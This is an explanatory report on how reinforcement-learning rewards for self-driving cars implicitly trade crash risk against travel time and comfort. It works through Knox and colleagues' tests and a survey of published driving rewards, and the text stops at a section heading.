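# How the rewards used to train self-driving cars trade crash risk against travel time and comfort

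## How a driving reward puts a price on a crash

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and after each one a rule called the reward function gives it a number. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that lead to higher totals. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe self-driving systems that use this method to decide when to change lanes, to plan a path, or to set steering and braking directly. For driving, the reward function usually adds points for progress and subtracts them for crashes, delay and rough handling.

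A driving reward is a single number, so it puts a crash on the same scale as a lost minute or a hard stop. A reward "accepts" a crash risk when the riskier way of driving has the higher average total. Most reward functions don't make clear how much crash risk they accept for a faster or smoother trip, or whether that amount is defensible.

### One trip in numbers

In an invented example, a car makes a 500-metre trip in a simulator that moves forward in one-second steps. At each step, the car earns 0.1 points for every metre of progress along its route and loses 0.2 points for the time. The crash penalty is 40 points.

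One simulated trip is an episode. It terminates when the car reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of time, and after that no further rewards arrive. The sum of the rewards over the episode is the return. Three versions of the trip come out like this:

| Trip | Progress | Time | Crash | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, arrives after 50 s | +50 | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| 12.5 m/s, arrives after 40 s | +50 | −8 | 0 | 42 |
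| 12.5 m/s, crashes halfway | +25 | −4 | −40 | −19 |

A policy is the rule that the car uses to choose an action in its current situation or, more strictly, to assign a probability to each possible action. Training aims to find the policy with the highest average return. The return has to be averaged because the same policy will arrive on some trips and crash on others.

Now compare two policies. The cautious one drives at 10 m/s and never crashes, so its average is 40. The hurried one drives at 12.5 m/s and crashes halfway with probability p, so its average is 42 − 61p. The hurried policy wins as long as p stays below 2/61, or 3.3%. By this calculation the reward accepts roughly one crash in 30 trips to save ten seconds. Nobody wrote that rate down. It follows from the three weights, and it is the reward's implied exchange rate: the amount of crash probability that the reward will accept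 for a given gain in progress, time or comfort. (A close relative, the indifference point, compares driving with staying parked.)

Of the 61 points the hurried car loses by crashing, 40 are the penalty. The other 21 are what it would have earned on the second half of the route, and it loses them only because a crash ends the episode. This second loss is easy to overlook, and in some reward functions it is much larger than the penalty.

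The same calculation applies to comfort. Suppose the reward also subtracts 0.5 points for a hard stop. The cautious car, halfway along its route, loses 60 points if it crashes, so a hard stop that loses no time raises its expected score only if it lowers the probability of a crash by more than 0.5/60, or about 1 in 120. If the reduction is smaller, driving on has the higher expected score.

Changing one weight alone changes the acceptable crash probability. If the crash penalty rises from 40 to 4,000, the hurried policy scores higher only if it crashes less than once in about 2,000 trips. If the penalty stays at 40 and the time cost doubles, the acceptable crash probability rises from 3.3% to 7%. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves it unchanged. The size of a crash penalty therefore means little without the other weights, and a reward with a penalty of 1,000 may accept a higher crash probability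 than one with a penalty of 10.

Even a good reward needs an exchange rate if the car is going to drive. Any real trip carries some chance of a crash, so if the crash penalty grew without limit, the best policy would be to stay parked.

Most training also uses a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that scales down a reward for each step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.99 and one-second steps, a reward 25 steps ahead counts for 78% of its full value. With steps of a tenth of a second, which are common in driving simulators, a crash ten seconds ahead counts for only 37%. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, leave discounting out when they assess published rewards. For tasks that end, they treat it as an aid to the learning algorithm, not as part of what the designer wants. The figures above leave it out too, but the algorithm optimises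 the discounted sum. Where the road ahead holds positive reward, discounting shrinks the future reward that a crash forfeits, so the learner may accept more crash risk than the undiscounted rate implies.

### The terms in use

Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so the car loses as much reward for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers therefore make the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed, or vary it by what the car hits. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses −10 for a collision with another vehicle, −15 for one with a pedestrian or cyclist, and +25 for arriving. Other safety terms penalize danger before a collision, for example when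 the time to collision (how long until impact if nobody changes course) drops below a threshold.

The progress term can be a bonus for reaching the goal, a reward for each metre travelled, a reward for speed, or a penalty for each second that passes. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Rule terms cover speed limits, lanes and right of way. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists less common terms, including a small bonus for every step without a collision and a penalty for jittery steering.

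The usual way to combine the terms is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × rules

Designers can set the weights by hand or estimate them from recordings of human drivers. Abouelazm and colleagues see no intuitive guidelines for balancing the weights by hand. The number of weights varies a lot. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained one network on a reward with terms only for reaching goals, colliding and leaving the road, and an otherwise identical network on a reward that added terms for comfort, lane position, speed, reversing and time. Not every reward is a simple sum. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by quality factors, such as speed and lane alignment, and then subtracts penalties.

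*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) mentions a case where the weights in a sum of objectives correspond to the market prices of different commodities. No market sets the weights for crashes and travel time in a driving reward, so the designer decides how many seconds of travel time count as much as a crash.

### A published reward with two terms

The simulator highway-env puts a car on a multilane highway among other traffic. In highway-env's *Rewards*, the developers give the reward for most of their environments as a speed term minus a collision term:

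R = a × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

Here v is the car's speed, and "collision" is 1 at a crash and 0 otherwise. In highway-env's default code, a is 0.4, b is 1, and the speed range is 20 to 30 m/s. The code also adds up to 0.1 for driving in the right-hand lanes, falling to zero in the leftmost lane. It then rescales the total so that the worst value becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The car makes one decision per second, the default in highway-env, and an episode ends after 40 seconds or at a crash, whichever comes first.

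We can use these numbers to calculate how much crash risk the reward trades for extra distance. Assume two cars that stay in the leftmost lane, with no discounting and no reward after the episode ends at 40 seconds. One car holds 20 m/s and never crashes, so it collects 0.667 points a second, or 26.7 in total. The other holds 30 m/s and collects 0.933 points a second, or 37.3 in total, but if it crashes at the twentieth second it ends with 18.0. The faster car has the higher average total as long as its probability of crashing is below 55%, and it covers an extra 400 metres if it finishes the episode.

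The fast car loses 19.3 points by crashing. Less than one of those points comes from the collision term, and the rest is reward the car would have earned if it had kept driving. Setting b to 2 lowers the acceptable crash probability to 32%, partly because the rescaling then gives more reward for each second the car survives.

The rescaling matters more than the developers suggest, because shifting a reward can change the best policy when a crash can end the episode. A constant added to every step rewards the car for still being on the road. The developers justify the rescaling on the ground that neither scaling nor shifting changes the best policy, but that holds only for scaling. Without the rescaling, the slow car's return is 0, while the fast car's is 16 if it survives and 7 if it crashes at the twentieth second. Under the raw reward, a fast drive that is certain to end in that crash therefore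 scores higher than a slow, safe one. The same mechanism is behind the developers' rule against negative rewards, since a car that expects to lose points at every step may do better by crashing early.

This does not mean that anyone has judged a 55% risk acceptable. The highway-env developers state that choosing a reward for realistic driving is a hard problem, which they do not address. Still, the default reward contains this rate, so any algorithm trained on that reward learns from it.

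### Goals and hints

A reward can include terms that express what the designer wants and terms that help the learner find it. A car that receives points only on arrival may drive for hours in a simulator without earning any, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. This practice is called reward shaping, which *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes as additional training reward that guides the learner.

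Hints can change the task. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which ones leave the best policy alone. The designer assigns a value, the potential, to every situation, and the extra reward at each step is the change in potential:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where Φ is the potential and γ the discount factor. With γ at 1, the extras over a whole trip add up to the final potential minus the starting one. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode can end, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and then the total is the same for every trip from a given start. Without further assumptions about the environment, Ng and colleagues showed, any other kind of addition can change which policy is best. The classical guarantee also assumes a potential that stays fixed, whereas many of the newer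 methods in Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, revise the extra signal during training.

This difference changes how many points a car loses by crashing. Under the original reward for the 500-metre trip, a car that crashes halfway keeps the 25 points it has collected. If the designer cares only about arrival and meant the points per metre as a hint, the reward can instead give 50 points on arrival and supply the same hints through a potential. The car then loses those 25 points when it crashes, so the total loss from a crash rises from 61 points to 86. As a result, saving ten seconds raises the expected reward only if the crash probability is below 2.3%, compared with 3.3% before, even though the crash penalty is unchanged.

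In practice, the distinction between goal and hint is unclear. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) penalises closeness to other vehicles, and the penalty rises quadratically inside a safe margin. The highway-env developers choose not to do this, and expect a learner to keep its distance because the car in front might brake. Knox and colleagues favour the second approach because they think a reward should measure outcomes and leave the means to the learner. They give the example of a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

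They do not object to trade-offs between things people actually want. Fuel costs money, and a reward that includes it will in principle trade some safety for fuel savings, but the effect on crashes should be negligible if fuel is weighted correctly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term "misweighting" for a reward that contains the right concerns but gets their relative importance wrong. A lenient exchange rate is an example of misweighting.

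### Judging a reward before training anything

When a trained car crashes often, its behaviour alone does not show whether the algorithm failed to find a better policy or the reward ranks frequent crashes above slower driving. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) makes this point about rewards in general, and adds that a test of the trained policy covers only the test environment. The same reward could encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different environment.

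Calculating directly from the reward avoids the confusion. The rates above were calculated without training a neural network, using only the reward formula, the length of a time step, the conditions that end an episode and some assumptions about the trip. Such a calculation cannot predict a crash rate, because a lenient reward does harm only if the car can gain speed by giving up safety and the learner discovers how, and a learner can drive badly even under a strict reward.

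The same questions apply outside reinforcement learning. Motion planners, programs that compare candidate paths and pick the best, usually minimise a cost, which, as Knox and colleagues note, is a reward with the sign reversed. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) has a collision cost of −1.5, a progress weight of 0.9 and a comfort weight of 0.15. When its developers tried other combinations of weights on a benchmark of difficult scenarios, performance changed little, but it dropped noticeably when they removed a term altogether. This is some evidence that the exact weights matter less than having the right terms. However, performance here means the benchmark's score, and a driving benchmark that combines crashes, progress and comfort into one number also sets an exchange rate between them.

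## Two tests that reveal the accepted crash risk

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for finding flaws in a reward function (preprint 2021; *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Two deal with crash risk. One compares the return for a crash with the return for not driving. The other calculates how often a car can crash before the reward function ranks driving below not driving.

Both use the same three trips:

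- **Crash:** the car drives without trouble until halfway to its destination, then crashes.
- **Parked:** the car stays where someone last parked it until the episode runs out of time.
- **Success:** the car reaches its destination.

### Ranking a crash against staying parked

The preference-ordering test compares the returns of two trips, one of which people agree is worse. The worse trip should have the lower return. A single pair in the wrong order shows that the reward is flawed, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw is unless people strongly prefer one trip to the other.

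Knox and colleagues chose to compare leaving the car parked with a drive that is certain to end in a crash. They presume that, outside exceptional circumstances, everyone with a stake in the trip would strongly prefer to leave the car parked. Staying parked should therefore have a higher return than crashing.

A reward can fail this test even though it penalises crashes. Knox gives a small example in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. A car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 point for crashing, so it ends with 3 points, while a parked car ends with 0. The reward therefore ranks the crash above staying parked, which is only apparent from the total for the whole trip.

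Passing the test is weak evidence of a good reward. In another of Knox's examples, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, which is the right order. But a policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% averages 4, so it scores higher than staying parked, even though hardly anyone would get into a car that crashes that often.

### Finding the indifference point

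The second test finds the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. The idea comes from decision theory. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Your ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, someone offers you a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjusts the odds until you like both options equally. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up your scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

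The continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory states that such a probability exists whenever someone ranks three options from worst to best. Knox and colleagues apply the method in the opposite direction. A reward function already supplies the numbers, so they solve for the lottery:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of a trip and p is the probability of success. Knox and colleagues call p the indifference point. From here on, this report uses that term for the crash probability, 1 − p, because it is easier to interpret.

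We can rearrange the equation to show where the answer comes from. Collecting the terms in p and 1 − p gives

p × [G(success) − G(parked)] = (1 − p) × [G(parked) − G(crash)]

and dividing gives

N = p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

N is the number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point. The numerator is what the car loses by crashing instead of staying parked, and the denominator is what it gains by arriving instead of staying parked. If the return is 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, each crash cancels the gain from five successful trips. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. In general, the accepted crash probability is 1 / (N + 1).

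The formula also covers the preference-ordering test. If the crash has a higher return than the parked trip, N is negative, and the reward ranks driving above parking even when a crash is certain.

N doesn't change if we multiply all three returns by the same positive number or add the same amount to each. Adding a constant to the reward at every *step*, as highway-env's rescaling does, can change N because the three trips last different numbers of steps.

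To make the result easier to compare with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it to kilometres per crash:

kilometres per crash = (N + 0.5) × route length

The car completes N full routes for every crash, and the extra 0.5 is the half route it covers before the crash. In the paper's worked example, the route is 1 km long, and the return is −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for a successful trip. The break-even probability of success, p, is then 0.25, and N is 5/15, or one success for every three crashes. For each crash, the car drives 0.33 km on successful trips and 0.5 km on the failed one, so driving and staying parked have the same expected return at 0.83 km per crash.

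### An intersection reward, line by line

*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) trains a simulated car to cross intersections that have no traffic lights. The car starts from a standstill and must find a gap in the traffic. The reward has only three terms: −0.01 for every 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. In the basic version of the task, a trial ends after 20 seconds if the car has neither crossed nor crashed.

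For a left turn across two lanes, Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and ignore discounting. The returns are:

| Trip | Time | Cost of time | Outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 2 s (10 steps) | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked | 20 s (100 steps) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Success | 4 s (20 steps) | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |

The reward passes the first test because a success scores higher than staying parked, and staying parked scores higher than a crash. For the second test, a crash is 9.1 points worse than staying parked and a success is 1.8 points better, so N is 9.1/1.8, or about 5.06. Driving and parking therefore score equally when the probability of success, p, is 0.835. Driving scores higher as long as the crash probability is below 16.5%, or about one crossing in six.

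To convert to kilometres, Knox and colleagues assume the route is six lane widths of 3.35 metres each, about 20 metres in all. The reward's indifference point is then (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km, or 0.11 km per crash.

They invite readers to try other assumptions. The assumed 4-second crossing time matters little. Isele and colleagues measured an average of 5.4 seconds for their best network on this turn, and putting that into the formula lowers the accepted crash probability only to 15.9%. Discounting matters a bit more. Applying the network's training discount factor of 0.99 at every 0.2-second step lowers the accepted probability to about 13%, mainly because it shrinks the time penalties a parked car receives late in the trial and so makes staying parked less bad. A longer time limit would raise the accepted probability.

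In 10,000 trials of this left turn, Isele and colleagues report collisions in 0.01% for their best network, far below the 16.5% indifference point. The two figures are compatible because the indifference point only compares driving with staying parked, and marks the crash risk above which parking would score better. A car that drives can also wait for a better gap, and another fifth of a second of waiting lowers its score by only 0.01 points, so the best policy can be far safer than the indifference point.

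Even within one reward, the accepted crash probability can vary greatly with the alternative. In the invented 500-metre trip, it was 3.3% for saving ten seconds. If the episode has a time limit of 60 seconds, a parked car loses 12 points. The hurried car scores 42 if it arrives and −19 if it crashes halfway, so N is 7/54. The accepted crash probability is then 89% when the alternative is parking.

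The comparison with parking matters in practice when safe gaps are rare. Isele and colleagues also tested a six-lane crossing in dense traffic, where they compared their networks with a simple rule that waits until the estimated time to collision is long enough. They tuned the rule to avoid collisions, and it never crashed, but it got across in only 39.2% of trials and ran out of time in the rest. The best network got across in 98.46% of trials and crashed in 0.84%, or about one in 119.

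We can estimate the average reward for the network and the rule from the published averages. Assuming crashes happen about 4 seconds into a trial, it is about 0.50 for the network and about −0.46 for the rule. The reward therefore strongly favours a network that crashes once in 119 crossings over a rule that never crashes but usually fails to cross. Isele and colleagues did not consider this crash rate good enough. They call a zero collision rate very important and say that shaping a reward to achieve it is a known difficulty.

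### Working backwards from a target

The formula also gives the crash penalty needed for a chosen level of safety. Suppose we want crossing the intersection and staying parked to have equal expected reward at one crash per 100,000 km, a round number chosen for illustration. On a route of 0.02 km, that is one crash per 5 million crossings. Each successful crossing earns 1.8 points more than staying parked, so the penalty must be about 1.8 × 5 million, or 9 million points, compared with the 10 points that Isele and colleagues used.

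This looks absurd partly because a target per kilometre suits intersections badly. Most of a 100,000 km drive is on road between intersections, where conflicts with other traffic are less frequent, but the calculation above gives the 20 metres inside the intersection the same crash allowance as any other 20 metres. If a car instead crosses one such intersection per kilometre and crashes nowhere else, it can crash once in 100,000 crossings and still meet the overall target. The penalty is then about 180,000 points, fifty times smaller. Setting the target per crossing would avoid the problem, but someone would still have to decide how much of the total risk to allow at intersections.

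Route length also distorts comparisons between rewards. If the three intersection returns applied to a 1 km route, the same reward's indifference point would be 5.6 km per crash instead of 0.11 km. The reward would look fifty times stricter, but the accepted crash risk would still be one trip in six. Knox and colleagues themselves criticise metrics based on distance per event when they discuss the reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. These metrics leave out context such as the complexity of the driving, and a count of collisions doesn't show how severe they were.

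Training software can also shrink a large crash penalty by clipping, which means cutting every reward off at a fixed maximum and minimum before the algorithm learns from it. Knox lists clipping as a hazard and gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the software clipped the intersection reward to between −1 and 1, the crash would return −1.1 and the accepted crash probability would rise to about 95%, whether the designer had set the penalty at −10 or −9 million.

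### Whose ranking, and whose risk tolerance

The preference-ordering test only requires people to agree that parking is better than a drive that is sure to end in a crash. The second test produces a number, and we can call it too lenient only by comparing it with a crash risk that people accept, which is harder to agree on. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, and expect the weight given to each group to vary by vehicle and region. They say the standard could come from one person or from a collective decision, such as regulation.

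There is also no neutral way to average everyone's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lotteries show how one person's options compare, but not whether that person has more at stake than someone else. A passenger and a pedestrian could have the same indifference point even if one cares much more about the result.

A person's preferences are usually assumed to be transitive: if someone thinks B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, they also think C is at least as good as A. Some philosophers doubt that this always holds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing among three cars compares one pair mainly on speed, another mainly on safety, and the third on beauty. A reward function that gives each trip a single return always ranks trips transitively, so it can't match preferences that aren't transitive.

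In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) assume transitive preferences and turn the pass-or-fail test into a score. A person compares pairs of trips, or pairs of lotteries over trips. The score is the number of pairs that the reward orders as the person does, minus the number it orders the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

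The score is useful for tuning weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies landed on the pad 63% of the time if they were trained on rewards from practitioners who saw the score, and 20% of the time otherwise. The study was small, with six people in one group and five in the other, and the rankings came from one expert, who was also one of the researchers.

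A good score can still be misleading about crash risk. Suppose the lottery with a 10% chance of crashing is added to Knox's three outcomes, which have returns of 10, 0 and −50, and a person ranks success first, then parked, then the lottery, then the certain crash. The reward agrees with the person on five of the six pairs and reverses only parked and the lottery, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score gives that pair the same weight as any other, even though the disagreement is over whether a car that crashes on a tenth of its trips should be on the road.

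### When people don't average

The second test compares averages, but people don't always judge risks by their averages. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often represent such caution by transforming the total so that each extra point counts for less. The paper argues that in some cases no reward paid out step by step can reproduce the transformed total. With three trips, a designer can always choose a crash penalty that matches a cautious person's indifference point, but the resulting reward may not match the same person's judgement about a different gamble, such as a small chance of a long delay.

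Some people would go further and reject the continuity axiom itself. They think that if an outcome is catastrophic enough, no chance of it, however small, is worth accepting for an ordinary benefit. Someone who thinks this about a fatal crash has no indifference point to compare with the reward's.

Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this position is harder to hold than it seems. He considers a person who, when there is no uncertainty, wants as much as possible of something that varies continuously, such as lifetime income. He argues that if this person accepts continuity in easy cases, along with transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, they can't reject continuity for catastrophes. Ordinary driving also counts against the position, since nearly everyone accepts a small risk of a fatal crash to get to work. Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes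 refuse to drive when the risk is significant, as in severe weather, which suggests that they have a threshold.

This dispute affects only the human side of the comparison. If a reward gives finite returns to the three trips and ranks them in the right order, an indifference point must exist. A learner that maximises the average return will therefore accept a crash in exchange for enough successful trips.

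### Returns that someone has to estimate

The arithmetic is simple, but published papers often omit its inputs. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and termination rules. They got the missing details for the other nine by writing to their authors.

Where information was still missing, they made assumptions that mostly favour the driver. They assumed that a successful drive incurs no unnecessary penalties and achieves the best plausible value of anything the reward encourages, such as speed. If nothing indicated the length of the route, they assumed 1 km. They also let the parked car's episode end when time ran out, although they suspected that most time limits exist only to keep training manageable and aren't part of the task.

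Assuming that the crash happens at the halfway point is another convention. It hardly affects the result for the intersection reward, where the time penalty is tiny next to the crash penalty, but it matters a lot when a reward gives points for every metre travelled. In the invented 500-metre trip with its 60-second limit, a hurried car that crashes immediately scores −40, and the accepted crash probability is 66%. If the car crashes halfway, the accepted probability is 89%. If it crashes anywhere beyond the first 333 metres, it has collected enough points to score higher than the parked car, so the same reward fails the preference-ordering test.

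## What the tests found in rewards published from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues applied both tests to published driving rewards and could calculate returns for nine of them. Seven of the nine ranked a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. The other two ranked them correctly, but their indifference points are one crash in 26 trips and one crash in six.

### The papers in the survey

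The survey covers 19 publications. Thirteen come from leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and are all the papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving that Knox and colleagues had found there when they began. The other six come from respected venues that focus more on self-driving.

Knox and colleagues studied ten of the 19 papers closely and say they chose them arbitrarily. One of the ten is *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019). Its task doesn't seem to allow collisions, so there is no crash return to calculate. Knox and colleagues didn't calculate returns for the other nine papers, but from reading those rewards they expect a similar share to fail.

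The ten papers, published from 2017 to 2020, are too few to give a precise failure rate for the field at that time, and they can't show what researchers do now. The survey also leaves out rewards that companies train on but don't publish.

### Nine rewards and their returns

Five of the nine rewards come from work in CARLA, a simulator of city streets. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator, with a reward given mainly for progress along the route. *CIRL* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) rewards speed and penalizes collisions and driving on the pavement or in the oncoming lane. *Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) also rewards speed, but subtracts a small amount at every time step. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving Using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel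 and Moutarde, 2020) rewards the car for matching a target speed on a planned path. *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives 100 points for arriving and smaller amounts for keeping clear of other vehicles.

The remaining four rewards cover very different tasks. The reward from Isele and colleagues is for driving through intersections. *Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning Based High-Level Driving Policy Determination* (Min, Kim and Huh, 2019) trains a car to overtake on a highway, and *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019) trains one to drive through a crowd. *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018) uses a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues warn against judging its reward by the standards of real roads.

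The table gives the returns that Knox and colleagues published, except the crash return for LeTS-Drive, which is recalculated because the published figure is a misprint. The last column is calculated from the three returns. "Any" means that driving has a higher return than parking even when a crash is certain.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Crash probability accepted over parking |
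|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | any |
| Jaritz and colleagues (racing game) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | any |
| Liang and colleagues | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | any |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | any |
| Min and colleagues | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | any |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | any |
| Wang and colleagues | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | any |
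| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| Cai and colleagues (LeTS-Drive) | −2,341.9 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% |

Returns in different rows aren't comparable, because each designer chose a different scale. The two positive returns for Min and colleagues are slightly off. The formula that Knox and colleagues print gives 667.1 for the crash and 1,354.3 for success, but the ranking stays the same.

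Under six of the seven rewards that fail, a car that crashes halfway earns roughly half as much as one that completes the trip. The crash penalty is so small that the car loses little more than what it would have earned on the second half of the route. That loss still gives the car a reason to avoid crashing, so failing the test doesn't mean that a reward encourages crashes or that a car trained on it will crash often. Knox and colleagues saw none of the blatantly catastrophic behaviour that badly designed rewards have produced in other tasks, perhaps because designers tune their rewards by trial and error until the car drives acceptably.

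Under two of the seven rewards, a car that crashes before making any progress can score higher than a parked one. Chen and colleagues subtract 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so a parked car loses 50 points by the time limit, while a car that crashes as soon as it sets off loses about 11. Wang and colleagues subtract 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time, and they also subtract points when the car is slower than its desired speed. By the same calculation, a car that crashes immediately loses about 50 points and one that stays parked loses 3,711.

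### The original CARLA reward

The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the CARLA simulator has five terms:

reward = 1 × Δd + 0.05 × Δv − 0.00002 × Δc − 2 × Δs − 2 × Δo

Each Δ is the change since the previous time step. The five quantities are metres of progress along the shortest route (d), speed in km/h (v), collision damage (c), and the fractions of the car that overlap the pavement (s) and the other lane (o). An episode ends when the car reaches the goal, collides, or takes longer than it would need to drive the shortest route at 10 km/h.

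Knox and colleagues assume a 1 km route and a car that reaches 60 km/h. In the crash, the car suffers total damage and ends up entirely in the other lane.

| Term | Crash halfway | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | +500 | +1,000 |
| Speed | +3 | +3 |
| Damage | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Other lane | −2 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 1,003 |

A parked car makes no progress and breaks nothing, so it scores 0.

On these assumptions, wrecking the car cancels the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. That distance depends on the unit of damage, which Knox and colleagues give as a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the crash above the parked car doesn't. If the simulator measured damage as momentum instead, a 1,500 kg car crashing at 60 km/h would register 25,000 kg·m/s and lose half a point. The damage figure would have to exceed 25 million for the crash to score below the parked car.

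The assumed route length hardly matters either. The car gets one point per metre, so after about two metres its points outweigh the lane penalty and it scores higher than a parked car.

The reward scores changes in the car's situation, so most of its penalties can be reversed. A car that moves fully into the oncoming lane loses 2 points and regains them when it returns to its own side. Without discounting, a detour through oncoming traffic therefore adds no net lane penalty unless the episode ends there. The speed term works the same way, since braking removes the points gained by accelerating. Potential-based shaping cancels out over a trip for the same reason, but here the terms that cancel include the lane and pavement terms, which are two of the only three penalties for dangerous driving.

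### LeTS-Drive

LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward of the nine by kilometres per crash. Each map is 40 metres square and contains one intersection or one curve, and the car has to get through it among pedestrians. The reward only subtracts points:

- 0.1 for every time step of a tenth of a second
- 0.1 for every step in which the car speeds up or slows down
- 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for hitting a pedestrian or a fixed obstacle, where v is the car's speed in m/s

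Arriving earns nothing. It only stops the charges.

Knox and colleagues used the results of the paper's best algorithm, which needed 29.6 seconds per successful trip and braked 18.2 times. Over an assumed path of 40 metres, its average speed was 1.35 m/s, or about 5 km/h, and they assumed that the collision happened at that speed. For the parked car, they ended the episode at 120 seconds, when the simulation stops.

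| Trip | Time | Speeding up and braking | Collision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | −14.8 | −0.9 | −2,326.2 | −2,341.9 |
| Parked | −120 | 0 | 0 | −120 |
| Success | −29.6 | −1.8 | 0 | −31.4 |

A crash scores 2,221.9 points lower than staying parked, and a successful trip scores 88.6 points higher, so each crash cancels the gain from about 25 successful trips. On average, driving scores the same as staying parked when 96.17% of trips succeed and 3.8% end in a crash, which is equivalent to one crash per 1.02 km.

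The probability and the distance match those in the paper, but the crash return doesn't. Knox and colleagues gave it as −515.71 in both their first preprint in 2021 and the 2023 journal version. That is the return for a car standing still at the moment of collision, which loses 14.8 points for time, 0.9 for braking, 500 for the crash and none for speed. If that return were right, the accepted crash probability would be 18% and the indifference point 0.2 km per crash. The published probability of 0.9617 follows from a crash return of −2,342, so the error seems to affect only the printed return.

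Because of the speed term, this reward penalizes faster collisions much more heavily. If the collision happened at 30 km/h and nothing else changed, the penalty would be about 70,000 points, and the accepted crash probability would fall to one in 790 trips, or one crash per 32 km. None of the other eight formulas includes the car's speed in a collision penalty, although the damage figure in CARLA may depend on speed.

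### The comparison with a drunk teenager

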